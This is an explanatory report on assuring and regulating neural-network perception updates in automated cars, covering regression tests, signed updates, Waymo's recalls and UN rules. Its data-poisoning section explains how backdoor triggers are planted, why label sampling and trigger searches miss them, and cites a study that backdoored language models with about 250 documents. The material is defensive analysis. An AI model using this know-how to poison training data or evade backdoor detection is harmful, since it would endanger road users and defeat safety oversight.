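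Engineers can also run both versions on the same scenes. Suppose both miss the same 0.8% of scenes, version 4 alone misses another 0.2%, and version 5 alone misses another 0.7%. Version 4 then misses 1% in total and version 5 misses 1.5%, but scenes that both miss or both get right don't affect the difference. About 2,800 scenes are therefore enough to detect it, compared with 15,400 if each version is tested on a separate set. The test would show about 20 pedestrians whom only version 5 misses and about six whom only version 4 misses, and engineers can examine each case. The saving depends on how much the errors overlap. If the errors were unrelated, the test would need about 7,700 shared scenes, which is still half as many as with separate sets.

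A network retrained until it passes a fixed library of scenes may handle those scenes well but others no better than before. Testers should therefore hide some scenes from the developers until the final test. Testing 100 conditions separately at the 5% level will also produce about five apparent differences by chance, so testers should repeat any surprising result on new scenes.

### What a valid signature proves

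Once the carmaker approves version 5, its server signs a short fingerprint of the update file with a secret key, and the car checks the signature with the matching public key. If the carmaker uses a single key and somebody steals it, the thief can sign any software, and every car will accept it.

Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute developed Uptane to limit this damage. It divides the decision about what to install between two servers. The image repository lists all the software the carmaker has approved, and its most important keys stay offline. The director repository chooses what each car should install, so it needs keys online. A car's main computers install a file only if the signed information from both repositories agrees.

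A thief with only the director's online keys can't make a computer that does Uptane's full check accept new malicious software, but can still withhold updates or combine approved versions that don't work well together. Uptane can also require several people to sign, so that one stolen key is not enough, and the carmaker can use offline root keys to replace a compromised key. Simple control units may check only the director's signature, which gives them less protection. A perception computer should have enough power for the full check.

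These checks establish who approved the file and that it arrived intact. Version 5 would pass all of them and still miss a quarter of pedestrians in low sun. A network trained on data that an attacker had altered would also pass if the carmaker then signed the network.

### Staged delivery and installation

A carmaker can limit the harm from a regression by updating a few cars first. Suppose version 5 causes a dangerous error once every 10,000 hours of driving, and the fleet has 100,000 cars that each drive an hour a day. If 1% of the cars receive the update, they drive 1,000 hours a day and have a 95% chance of at least one such error within about 30 days. If all the cars receive it at once, about ten such errors happen every day.

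The first group of cars to receive the update should include cars in different climates, since a trial in a cloudy city would provide little evidence about performance in low sun. Somebody also has to notice the errors, which is difficult when the car never detected the pedestrian.

Installing an update also carries risks, so the regulation requires the carmaker to tell the user what the update is for, how long it will take and which functions may be unavailable. The car must have enough power to finish the installation. If installing the update while driving could be unsafe, the carmaker must ensure that nobody can drive the car until the installation ends. If installation fails, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

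### Waymo's software recalls

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how a regression can pass through such a process, although the change was in the software that predicts other road users' behaviour rather than in perception. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release of 20 August 2025 changed the predictions, and some cars that were stopping for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way. They drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

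Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September. The first known case came on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October a Waymo committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule, and the company delivered it in stages to all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, after every car had received the new software. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations related to the problem and no collisions.

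The Austin school district documented 19 violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured the district about its software updates. Some of the cars involved may not yet have received the fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

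On 12 January 2026, almost two months after the rollout ended, another Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) says that the worker answered "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The immediate cause was different this time, so the November fix may have worked as intended. A test that confirmed the fix would still have been too narrow to show that the cars would stay stopped for school buses.

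The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents had occurred after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

It has also recalled its software for other reasons.

| Recall | Problem | Vehicles | Response |
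|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not always stop for floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Restrictions on where and when the cars drive, with a final fix to follow |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | Nearly 3,900 | Pause in freeway rides in four areas |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Halt to US freeway operations, with the fix still in development |
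| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for manual traffic control | 4,488 | Software update, completed on 6 November |

The floodwater figures come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The November fleet size comes from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes the two responses.

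CBS News reports in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that three Waymo cars entered a closure on US Route 101, despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions after similar incidents in May. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that its corrections work.

Waymo's recalls show that evidence that an update was completed can be much weaker than evidence that it corrected the cars' behaviour. The number of recalls is a poor measure of overall safety, since Waymo owns every car and can update the whole fleet within days. Its injury-crash rate is also far below that of human drivers.

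### Do old miles and tests still count?

Engineers and regulators can respond to an update in roughly three ways. They can validate the vehicle again from the beginning, test what the change might affect, or rely on audits of the company's processes.

The argument for full revalidation is that nobody can trace the effects of retraining through a network. Rerunning every recorded test is practical because the process is mostly automated, but repeating the driving would take too long. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis that each drive ten hours a day at an average of 15 mph would need about 20 months to cover the 275 million miles in the earlier calculation about deaths. A company that updates its software every few weeks would never finish the driving before the next update, and requiring it to finish before each release would also delay safety fixes.

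Change-based revalidation avoids this by keeping evidence that the update does not affect. For a retrained perception network, the division might look like this:

| Evidence | What the carmaker can keep |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Most of it, if the car's functions and operating conditions stay the same |
| Tests of the brake controller | The results, if it receives the same kind of requests |
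| Library of test scenes | The scenes, but not the old network's scores |
| Runtime monitor | The design, but perhaps not its thresholds |
| Joint misses with a second channel | The test method, but not the measured share |
| Driving record | Some evidence about the unchanged parts and the company |

The rows for the monitor and the joint misses give reason to doubt the claim that evidence for independent checks survives an update. A checker's rules may stay valid when the network changes, but the new network and the second channel may miss the same objects more often than before. A monitor that looks at the network's internal values may need new reference values, because retraining changes what the internal values mean.

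The school-bus case shows the risk of drawing the boundary of a software change too narrowly. Waymo changed its predictions, and an older feature that used them behaved dangerously. According to Waymo, this behaviour first appeared with the August 2025 release, so the tens of millions of driverless miles driven before then could not have revealed it.

An audit can confirm that a company runs regression tests without showing that version 5 passed the right ones. Supporters of audited processes can answer that authorities can't test every version, and that a company with good processes should produce good updates most of the time. Past releases are some evidence of this, but even 20 good releases in a row would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of the company's releases are bad, assuming each is an independent sample of its work.

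China gives its authorities a larger role before an update is delivered. In February 2025 its industry ministry and market regulator told manufacturers to file updates with the authorities before sending them, and to obtain approval if an update changes approved characteristics. Manufacturers may not use an update to conceal a defect. In April 2025, weeks after three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance, the ministry also told carmakers not to test unfinished functions on customers' cars. The mandatory standard GB 44496-2024, in force since 1 January 2026, requires an update management system much like the UN one and includes tests of the vehicle's update functions. Filing makes it harder to release a hasty update unnoticed, but officials would need test results broken down by condition to find the regression in low sun.

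The most defensible approach is to rerun all the recorded tests for every version and use impact analysis to decide which track and road tests to repeat. Miles driven on old versions can then support claims about unchanged parts of the system, such as the brakes or the remote staff. To support broader claims with those miles, a company could publish its crash rates by release so that outsiders could see how much the rates vary.

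### An urgent patch

Suppose that just after version 5 goes out, somebody publishes a way to break into the car's telematics unit. The security team wants to send a patch within days, because an attacker could use the weakness to reach the whole fleet. The safety team wants six weeks for its usual tests, since a faulty patch would also reach every car.

The carmaker can often gain time by closing the route into the car, for example by blocking the vulnerable connection on its servers or switching off remote commands. Fiat Chrysler used this approach in 2015, when the mobile network began to block remote access to the Jeeps before most owners had installed the new software. Waymo took a similar step on the day a car drove into floodwater, restricting the fleet's operation through weather controls and map changes while it continued to work on the final fix.

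The evidence needed also depends on which components the patch changes. If it changes only the telematics unit, checksums can prove that the perception files are identical, and the safety team can concentrate on the connections between the telematics unit and the perception system. If it changes the perception computer but isn't meant to change its results, engineers can run the old and patched software on the same recordings. Identical outputs with the same timing are strong evidence that the old test scores still apply. If the outputs differ, the safety team has to treat the patch like a new model, and the car may have to run with fewer functions in the meantime.

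A staged release of an urgent patch should last hours or days, because attackers can compare the patched software with the old version to find the weakness. Even a short first stage can reveal cars that fail to restart.

### A return to the old model

Suppose reports from the fleet reveal version 5's problem with low sun, and the safety team wants to return to version 4. The cars will not install it. Each car stores the number of the newest version it has accepted and rejects lower numbers, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall old, correctly signed software and exploit its known weaknesses.

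The carmaker can solve this by releasing a version 6 that combines the patched code with the network parameters from version 4. The cars accept it as new, and the security fixes stay in place. Engineers still have to test the combination, since the newer code may prepare camera images differently from the code the version 4 network was trained with. They can build and test this package before releasing version 5, so it is ready if needed.

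Blocking old software can also interfere with recovery from a failed installation. A car can avoid this by keeping the previous version in a second area of memory and raising the stored minimum version number only after the new version has started correctly.

Going back to the old model may be the wrong choice even when the car can install it. By the table's figures, for every 100,000 pedestrians, going back would prevent 150 misses in low sun but add 315 by day and at night. If the function is designed to operate only in certain conditions, the carmaker might do better to keep version 5, switch the function off in low sun with a clear warning to the driver, and retrain the network again.

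## Who controls the model from training data to retirement

Most of what determines a network's behaviour lies outside its code, so a carmaker needs to control more than the code. For example, it can combine the parameters from version 4 of a perception network with newer code only if it has kept those parameters. To find out why version 5 fails in low sun, it also needs the images, labels and settings that produced both versions.

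### Records for each model version

| Item | What to record | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Collected data | Place, date and camera of each recording | Nobody can find all the images from a faulty camera |
| Labels | Who made them, and under which instructions | A mistaken instruction carries over into later versions |
| Pretrained model | Its source, checksum and training history | The new network inherits an unknown weakness |
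| Training settings | Code version, weighting of the data, random starting values | Engineers can't separate the effect of new data from that of new settings |
| Test sets | Their contents, and who has seen them | Test images slip into the training data and inflate the scores |
| Model file | The parameters, their checksum and the releases that contain them | Test results can't be tied to the model in the car |
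| Field data | The model version in the car, and why the car kept the recording | Engineers blame the new version for the old one's errors |
| Withdrawal | Who can order it, on what evidence, and what replaces the model | A version with a known defect stays on the road |

The carmaker has to keep the model file itself because repeating the training may not reproduce it exactly. If privacy law requires the carmaker to delete some images, as it may, the record should show which model versions had already been trained on them. UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* lists insufficient documentation and traceability as one of seven risks that affect an AI system throughout its life.

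### Tracing a missed pedestrian

Suppose a car running version 5 is heading west on a January afternoon and does not brake for a pedestrian. The driver swerves and avoids a collision. The car's log contains the checksum of the model file, which confirms the version. The raw images show a dark figure against a bright sky. Engineers run version 4 on the same images and it detects the pedestrian, so the update becomes the main suspected cause.

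The training record shows that version 5 used all of version 4's data plus 40,000 night images, with the same settings and pretrained model. A new contractor's staff labelled the night images under instructions to skip any figure visible only as a silhouette. Pedestrians in front of a low sun are silhouettes too, so the network may have learned to treat them as background.

This is plausible but unproven. The engineers correct the labels, change nothing else, retrain the network, and test it on low-sun scenes. If the share of missed pedestrians falls from 25% to about 10%, the instruction was probably the cause. They should repeat the training a few times with different random starting values to see how much the result varies by chance.

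The approval record shows why the carmaker released version 5. It links the checksum to the impact assessment, the test results and the person who accepted them. In this example, the release limit applied only to the overall miss rate, and version 5 met that limit with a rate of 0.84%. The carmaker therefore has to correct the limit as well as the labels, and check whether any other model used the same night images.

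The UN rules adopted in June 2026 should make the first steps easier for automated driving systems. According to the law firm Bennett Jones, writing on Mondaq, these vehicles must have a data storage system, and manufacturers must report critical events promptly, with a follow-up within 30 days where required. A manufacturer can easily look up a checksum in that time, but it may not be enough to retrain and retest a network if someone first has to reconstruct how it was made.

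### Data poisoning

The contractor's instruction was an honest mistake, but an attacker can also plant errors in the training data. This is called data poisoning. Crude poisoning, such as swapping thousands of labels at random, tends to lower test scores, so developers have a good chance of noticing it.

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to find. The attacker might add training images of stop signs that have a small yellow square on them and are labelled "speed limit". The network learns this exception along with the normal rule, because both reduce its errors in training. It still recognises ordinary stop signs, so it does well in normal tests, but it mistakes a real stop sign for a speed limit sign when the attacker puts a yellow square on it. The adversarial stickers described earlier exploit a weakness that the network already has, whereas a poisoner creates the weakness and chooses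 the sticker in advance.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this in *BadNets* (2017) with a detector for US street signs. A sticker made it classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. After they retrained the network for another task, the trigger still lowered accuracy by 25% on average. This is a reason to ask where a pretrained model came from. The developers in BSI's stop-sign example started from an autonomous truck's network, and a trigger in that network could have survived their retraining.

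Checking a sample of the labels helps less than one might expect. Suppose an attacker alters 52 of the roughly 52,000 images in the stop-sign example, or 0.1%, and reviewers check a random 2% of the dataset. The probability that they see none of the altered images is

0.98⁵² ≈ 35%

On average, reviewers see one label that an attacker has changed. If 1% of the labels are wrong by accident, they also see about ten accidental errors, so they have no obvious reason to treat the attacker's label as an attack. Some attackers leave the labels correct and alter only the images, which makes a label check even less useful.

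Whether 52 images would be enough depends on the network and the trigger. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a trigger in language models of very different sizes, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the result may not hold for networks that process camera images. If it does, the number of poisoned images matters more than their share of the dataset, and enlarging the dataset gives little protection.

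### What four common controls miss

| Control | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records for images and labels | Data of unknown origin, and untraceable later changes | Data that somebody falsified before the first entry |
| Signed model files | Changes to the model after signing | Anything the network learned before signing |
| Access control | Most outsiders, and changes that need a second person's approval | Staff and contractors who misuse the access they have |
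| Separately held test data | Scores inflated by training on the test images | Triggers that appear in no test image |

Provenance records are most valuable after somebody has found a problem. If a labeling contractor turns out to be unreliable, the carmaker can use them to identify within minutes every model trained on that contractor's labels, instead of suspecting all its models.

Separate test data also needs separately made labels. If the contractor had also labelled the test set under the same instructions, the silhouettes would have been unlabelled in both sets. Testing would not have penalized version 5 for missing them, and the low-sun regression might have gone unnoticed until a car failed to brake.

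None of the four controls reliably catches a competent insider who plants a trigger. Developers can search a trained network for small patterns that push many images towards the same wrong answer, but an attacker who knows the search method can design a trigger that evades it. The controls are still very valuable because they make an attack harder and the clean-up faster, but a carmaker shouldn't cite them as proof that a network has no backdoor.

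### Learning in the vehicle

These controls all assume that the car runs the network the carmaker tested. If cars kept learning on the road, each would adjust its own parameters, and after a month a fleet of 100,000 cars could contain 100,000 different models. No test result would apply to any of them with certainty. An attacker could also poison a single car's model by repeatedly showing it misleading scenes.

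According to Bennett Jones, UN Regulation 185 and its companion, Global Technical Regulation 26, assume that automated driving software will not learn in the vehicle in a way that changes its driving in real time. The firm's heading calls this a "prohibition", but its text describes an assumption, which is weaker. Manufacturers can see from it what kind of system the approval methods were designed for, but they can still argue about borderline cases.

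A car can change how it drives without retraining its perception network. For example, it may correct the alignment of its camera, adjust its braking to worn tyres, or store its owner's preference for a long gap to the car in front. Six months before the draft rules were adopted, CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025), a submission from the suppliers' and carmakers' associations, proposed clarifying their statement on AI. GlobalAutoRegs lists "software parameter adaptation" among the work items for the next phase of the UN rules.

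A paper on AI in regulated vehicle systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, rules out incremental training in the field. Manufacturers can still use recordings from their fleets to retrain the network centrally, but the paper treats a retrained system as a new version, which must be validated, verified and assessed again before it is delivered as a controlled update under Regulation 156.

This position isn't binding. The UN's informal working group on AI is still drafting its reference document. A one-year extension of its mandate gives it until June 2027 to submit a formal version, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). When the UN's vehicle-regulation forum decided in March 2025 to set up the group, the EU's representative emphasised that the group's work should not prejudge later regulation (session report in UNECE's *AI*, 2025).

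### Audit the company or check each release?

"Renewed assessment" leaves open whether an authority has to assess the new version or the manufacturer can do it under supervision. The Netherlands favours the second. In a presentation dated 22 October 2026 for the AI group's Tokyo meeting, it proposed that manufacturers run an AI management system alongside those for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the system would cover the data lifecycle, model development, verification and validation, change control, and monitoring in operation. Regulators would then not need product-specific AI tests or re-approval of model updates.

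The proposal has practical advantages. If a company released a new model every two weeks and an authority took six weeks to assess each one, the authority would have to assess three at a time for that company alone. Tests of a finished model also reveal little about the organisation that made it. In April 2026 the UK proposed adding six organisational risks to the AI group's catalogue (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). They include developers who are not independent of the people verifying their work, safety processes that degrade over time, and poor control of suppliers. An auditor who read the labelling contractor's instructions might have spotted the silhouette problem before anyone trained version 5.

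But a carmaker could follow an audited system faithfully and still release version 5, which is the argument for technical checks. Checking the results separately for each condition would have revealed the low-sun problem, whatever its cause.

It is also unclear what standard the auditors would use. The UK and Germany proposed the AI group partly because approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing AI development. A year later, Sweden's representative still saw a need to clarify how authorities and their technical services should assess AI. The Dutch proposal refers to ISO/IEC 42001, but that is a general standard for managing AI in any organisation and sets no limit on how often a perception system may miss pedestrians. Manufacturers may have mixed feelings. They would welcome fewer re-approvals, but in September 2026 their associations objected to a different proposal because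 it could lead to two or three approvals of the same management system.

Regulators elsewhere combine the two approaches. Using medical devices as its example, BSI (2026) describes assessments under the EU's AI Act that include an audit of the quality management system and verification of the models and datasets. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026) describes a similar process at the Dutch vehicle authority RDW for driver-assistance systems that need an exemption from existing rules. The process includes a company-wide audit, checks of the simulation tools, track tests and driving on public roads. After approval, RDW and the manufacturer keep monitoring the vehicles, and software updates require an assessment of their impact on the exemption.

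A combination seems best for perception models as well. The authority would audit the manufacturer and agree on limits with it for each important condition. The manufacturer would submit its results for every release, and only a version that exceeded a limit would need full re-approval. The authority could also keep its own hidden test scenes and run each new model on them, which might take hours rather than weeks. These scenes would have to be recorded with the right cameras. The authority would also have to replace them regularly, because a manufacturer that sees its scores after every release gradually learns what the test contains.

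### End-to-end models

Testing perception on hidden scenes requires a perception output to score. An end-to-end model may not have one, because a single network turns sensor data into a driving decision or even steering and braking commands. It can brake for a pedestrian without producing a box labeled "pedestrian".

In October 2026 Japan asked the UN group on automated driving to examine end-to-end models. GlobalAutoRegs's summary lists benefits, such as flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps. It also lists three concerns: outsiders have limited insight into the model's decisions, tests are hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the root cause of a crash. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB could trace how Uber's software had classified Elaine Herzberg. With an end-to-end model, the log might contain only the camera images and a late braking command.

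Gouweleeuw and Mostert see a similar problem under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. They explain that engineers can't always confine an end-to-end system to the regulation's specific limits, and that traditional repeatable tests don't suit it well. Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law allows an exemption if the manufacturer explains the conflict and presents test results showing at least equivalent safety. The approval initially covers only a specific territory, such as one member state.

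Developers can reply that Regulation 185 requires a safety case for the whole driving system, not a separate perception score. Simulation, track tests and driving on real roads support that case, and an end-to-end system can go through all of them. Japan's follow-up, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, reports broad agreement among governments and industry that the regulation is generally applicable and that end-to-end systems should not be a special case. The respondents also recognised explainability and root-cause analysis as important, and Japan wants to discuss whether the rules or their guidance need changes.

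Developers can also train the network to show the objects it detects alongside its driving commands, but the part that draws a box round a pedestrian may have little influence on the part that brakes. Engineers can test the connection by removing the pedestrian from a recording and running the model again. If the car still brakes at the same place, it was reacting to something else, perhaps a crossing or the shadow of a tree. Such tests can restore some of the lost insight, one scene at a time, but they don't give the authority a miss rate to compare between versions.

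### Suppliers and the US software rule

Many carmakers buy their perception software and never see the training data. Bennett Jones notes that the safety duties under the new UN rules extend to suppliers and software developers. In the silhouette example, the carmaker could trace the error to the labels only if its contract gave it or an independent examiner access to the supplier's records.

The UK and its approval authority, the VCA, have considered letting suppliers get approval for an automated driving system as a "separate technical unit", as they can for some other vehicle parts. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid repeating the same assessment for every vehicle type. It could also lead suppliers to withhold information from carmakers and leave legal responsibility unclear. The proposal still includes validation in the vehicle. This makes sense for perception, because a camera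 mounted higher or behind a different windscreen gives the same network different images.

A US Commerce Department rule of January 2025 also bars passenger vehicles from the US market if their connectivity or automated-driving software comes from companies with a sufficient link to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a ban on connectivity hardware follows with model year 2030. The rule responds to the risk that a government could order a supplier to misuse a later update or its access to the cars, a risk that tests handle poorly.

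It does much less to control the model. Its automated-driving provisions cover only systems that perform the whole driving task, which excludes the perception network in an ordinary emergency braking system. A supplier's nationality also doesn't determine whether its labels are correct, and an attacker anywhere can try to poison public images that an American developer downloads.

### When support ends

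Cars often outlast the support for their software. The average car in the United States is almost 13 years old. ISO/SAE 21434 requires companies to have a procedure for telling customers when cybersecurity support ends, but it doesn't set a minimum support period.

A car without updates becomes riskier because researchers or criminals find new weaknesses that nobody patches, and because the roads gradually change while its neural network stays the same. The UN group's risk catalogue lists the second problem under "distribution shift" and "concept drift".

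Support can also end without warning. When the electric-car maker Fisker went bankrupt in 2024, a leasing company that was buying about 3,000 of its cars learned that it could not simply move them to a server outside Fisker's control. A carmaker could deposit its model files, signing keys and training records with a third party so that someone else could sign a patch if the carmaker went bankrupt. Retraining the network would still take money and people who understand it.

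What should happen when nobody is left to monitor a model depends on what the model does. An automated driving system should stop operating, because manufacturers are expected to report on its safety every year under the UN framework. The framework also requires that the system can be switched off remotely and can't restart without authorisation, so a bankrupt company has to transfer this control to somebody else or switch the system off before closing.

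In a car with a driver, switching off emergency braking when its model is no longer supported is often worse than leaving it on. Based on the figures for version 4, an unsupported model that still resembles its tested state detects about 99 in 100 pedestrians, and without it the driver has no backup. The carmaker could leave emergency braking on but disconnect the car from the mobile network, which would close the main route for remote attacks. The owner would lose the phone app and, in many cars, the automatic emergency call after a crash.

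## Whether safety and security need one assurance case

A security team would probably disconnect an unsupported car from the mobile network even though the car would lose automatic emergency calls, but a safety team might refuse to. How the carmaker organises its assurance cases largely determines whether the two teams discover that they disagree.

### Three ways to organise the argument

In a merged case, one argument supports the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe, whether or not somebody attacks it. For a claim such as "the car stops at junctions where it must give way", engineers address a broken camera, low sun and an intruder in the same document. This makes it less likely that two teams will each leave a hazard to the other. Engineers also have to settle conflicts, such as the one over the mobile network, before they can finish the argument.

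With two linked cases, each team keeps its own argument and agrees on what to exchange. For example, the safety case might assume that every brake request is genuine, and the security case then has to support that assumption. ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 are both closer to this approach than to a single case, since they call for communication between the two disciplines. Separate cases can also be revised at different speeds. A newly published weakness can force the security team to revise its case within days, while the safety team can leave its own case alone as long as the assumption holds.

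Separate regimes give safety and security different rules, auditors and certificates. Experts can then assess each subject, which matters because people who know cryptography rarely know much about braking distances. Separation also prevents a safety manager with a launch date to meet from overruling a security finding. The weakness is that nobody may check the assumption that brake requests are genuine, because the safety auditor may accept it as a security matter and the security auditor may never see it.

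ISO/TS 5083, ISO's 2025 guidance on designing and validating automated driving systems, is closest to the linked arrangement. It mainly covers safety and includes cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety.

### Failing to stop at a junction, analysed twice

For example, a robotaxi might approach a stop sign at 50 km/h while a lorry crosses from the left. The hazard is that the robotaxi doesn't stop. In a hazard analysis (HARA), analysts would probably rate the severity S3, because a side impact at that speed can kill, and the exposure E4, because a city car meets such junctions on almost every trip. Nobody in the car can brake, so controllability is C3. The classes add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. With an attentive driver, analysts might choose C2, which gives ASIL C.

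The threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434 starts with the assets an attacker could interfere with, such as the brake request, and the properties of them that matter, such as integrity and availability. Analysts rate the safety, financial, operational and privacy impact of losing each property. They then trace the paths an attacker could take and rate how feasible each one is. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the company decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

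The safety rating uses the HARA's severity classes, so S3 becomes "severe". Attack feasibility replaces exposure. One method in the standard adds points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attack needs. On its example scale, 13 points or fewer mean high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The scores below are illustrative guesses on that scale.

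| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bag over the stop sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High | 5 |
| Put an adversarial pattern on the sign | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 14 | Medium | 4 |
| Break in remotely through an unknown weakness | 19 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 30 | Very low | 2 |
| Break in remotely after somebody publishes the method | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | High | 5 |

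The last two rows describe the same car. Its risk value rises from 2 to 5 on the day of publication, although the manufacturer has changed nothing, whereas a HARA rating rarely changes this suddenly when the car stays the same.

The bag scores 5, but an overgrown hedge can hide a sign just as well, so the safety analysts have probably already listed a hidden sign as a triggering condition.

The ratings also ignore scale. A single fatal crash is enough for the highest safety rating, "Severe", so an intrusion that could reach 3,000 cars gets the same impact rating as a bag over one sign. While the weakness remains unknown, the intrusion's risk value is lower than the bag's. A company can add a measure of scale to its own method, and companies with connected fleets should do so.

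### Why exposure statistics do not transfer to an attacker

Exposure works in a HARA because faults don't choose their moment. Suppose braking fails at random once in a million hours, and the car spends 1% of its time approaching a junction with traffic crossing its path. If the two are independent, they coincide once in 100 million hours:

10⁻⁶ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸ an hour

An intruder who can block the brakes will wait until the car approaches such a junction, so the 1% chance of the car being there when the brakes fail rises to nearly 100%. The one-in-a-million rate no longer applies either, because it describes parts that fail by chance. An intruder who blocks the brakes of 3,000 cars at once doesn't need to wait, since about 30 of them will be approaching such a junction at that moment.

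Allowing for an attacker can change a rating a lot. In the NHTSA brake study, the failure of stability control during an evasive manoeuvre was rated only ASIL B because exposure was low (E2). An attacker could create that situation with a false obstacle and disable stability control at the same time. If analysts raise exposure to E4 to allow for this, the rating becomes ASIL D. But the higher level mostly requires better hardware diagnostics and stricter development, which do little against an attacker with a stolen key.

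The security team can still reuse much of the HARA, including the list of hazards, the severity ratings and the time available to react, because these do not depend on what causes the crash.

### What a joint analysis adds

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts draw the control loop, from sensors through software to brakes, and look for commands that would be unsafe if they came at the wrong time, ended too soon, or never came. In *STPA-SafeSec*, Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues (2017) extended the method by considering attacks alongside accidental causes in the same loop. They then mapped the loop onto the actual computers and networks to find where an attacker could reach it. Their worked example was an electricity grid, but the same steps apply to a car.

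For the junction, the unsafe event is that the brakes receive no usable request in time.

| Part of the loop | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Road to camera | Low sun hides the sign | Somebody alters the sign |
| Camera to perception | The camera repeats an old image | An intruder substitutes a recording |
| Driving software to brakes | The brake controller rejects a genuine request | An intruder blocks the request |
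| Remote staff to car | A worker gives a wrong answer | An intruder sends a false answer |
| Update server to car | A retrained network misses more signs | A thief signs a harmful model |

A careful HARA and a careful TARA might together find every entry in this table, but a joint analysis is more likely to reveal how a remedy in one column causes a problem in the other. Suppose the security team adds an authentication code with a counter to each message to stop forged brake requests. After a computer restarts, the sender's counter and the brake controller's may disagree, and the controller then rejects genuine requests until they match again. If that takes half a second at 50 km/h, the car travels 7 metres without braking.

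The safety team might want the controller to obey any brake request, genuine or not, because braking unnecessarily is usually safer than failing to brake. But an intruder could then stop the car on a motorway. The safety and security teams might agree on a requirement that neither would have reason to write alone: the controller may brake gently on a doubtful request and must match the counters within, say, 50 milliseconds.

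There is little evidence about how much more such joint methods find. In 2015 Schmittner, Ma and colleagues applied two other joint methods, FMVEA and CHASSIS, to the same automotive case. FMVEA lists the failures and threats for each part of a system. In CHASSIS, experts work from diagrams of how people use and misuse the system. FMVEA can easily miss an attack that needs several steps because it examines one part at a time, and the results of CHASSIS depend on which experts take part. The study covered a single case, and the team included people who had developed FMVEA.

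A better study would give several teams the same vehicle design with known problems planted in it, then compare how many each team found and how many hours it spent. Until somebody runs one, the argument for joint methods rests mostly on examples like the counter. Those examples are enough to justify using joint methods where safety and security measures interact, but perhaps not for the entire vehicle.

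### UN Regulation 155

The UN rules began with separate regimes. Regulation 155, in force since January 2021, requires a manufacturer to run an audited cybersecurity management system covering development, production and the years after sale. The system's certificate lasts at most three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must also assess the risks, including the threats listed in an annex, and show that it has dealt with them. It must monitor for attacks, respond to them and report to the authority at least yearly. In the EU, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

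An authority can learn from this process whether the company looked for ways an attacker could get into the brake controller, but not how often the car fails to stop at junctions for other reasons, which the regulation was never meant to cover.

### UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum voted for two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how they differ. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU and Japan, recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) is a template for national rules under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States and China. Both cover systems that do all the driving within their operating conditions, even if a person must sometimes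 take over.

The two texts share most of their technical content. According to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan explained that both texts depend more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on fixed tests with pass marks. A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and afterwards must monitor its vehicles and report safety events.

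GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposed wording that would let manufacturers define that driver using different methods, or several together, as long as they explain their choice. The wording does not rank the methods, so two companies could pass against rather different imaginary drivers.

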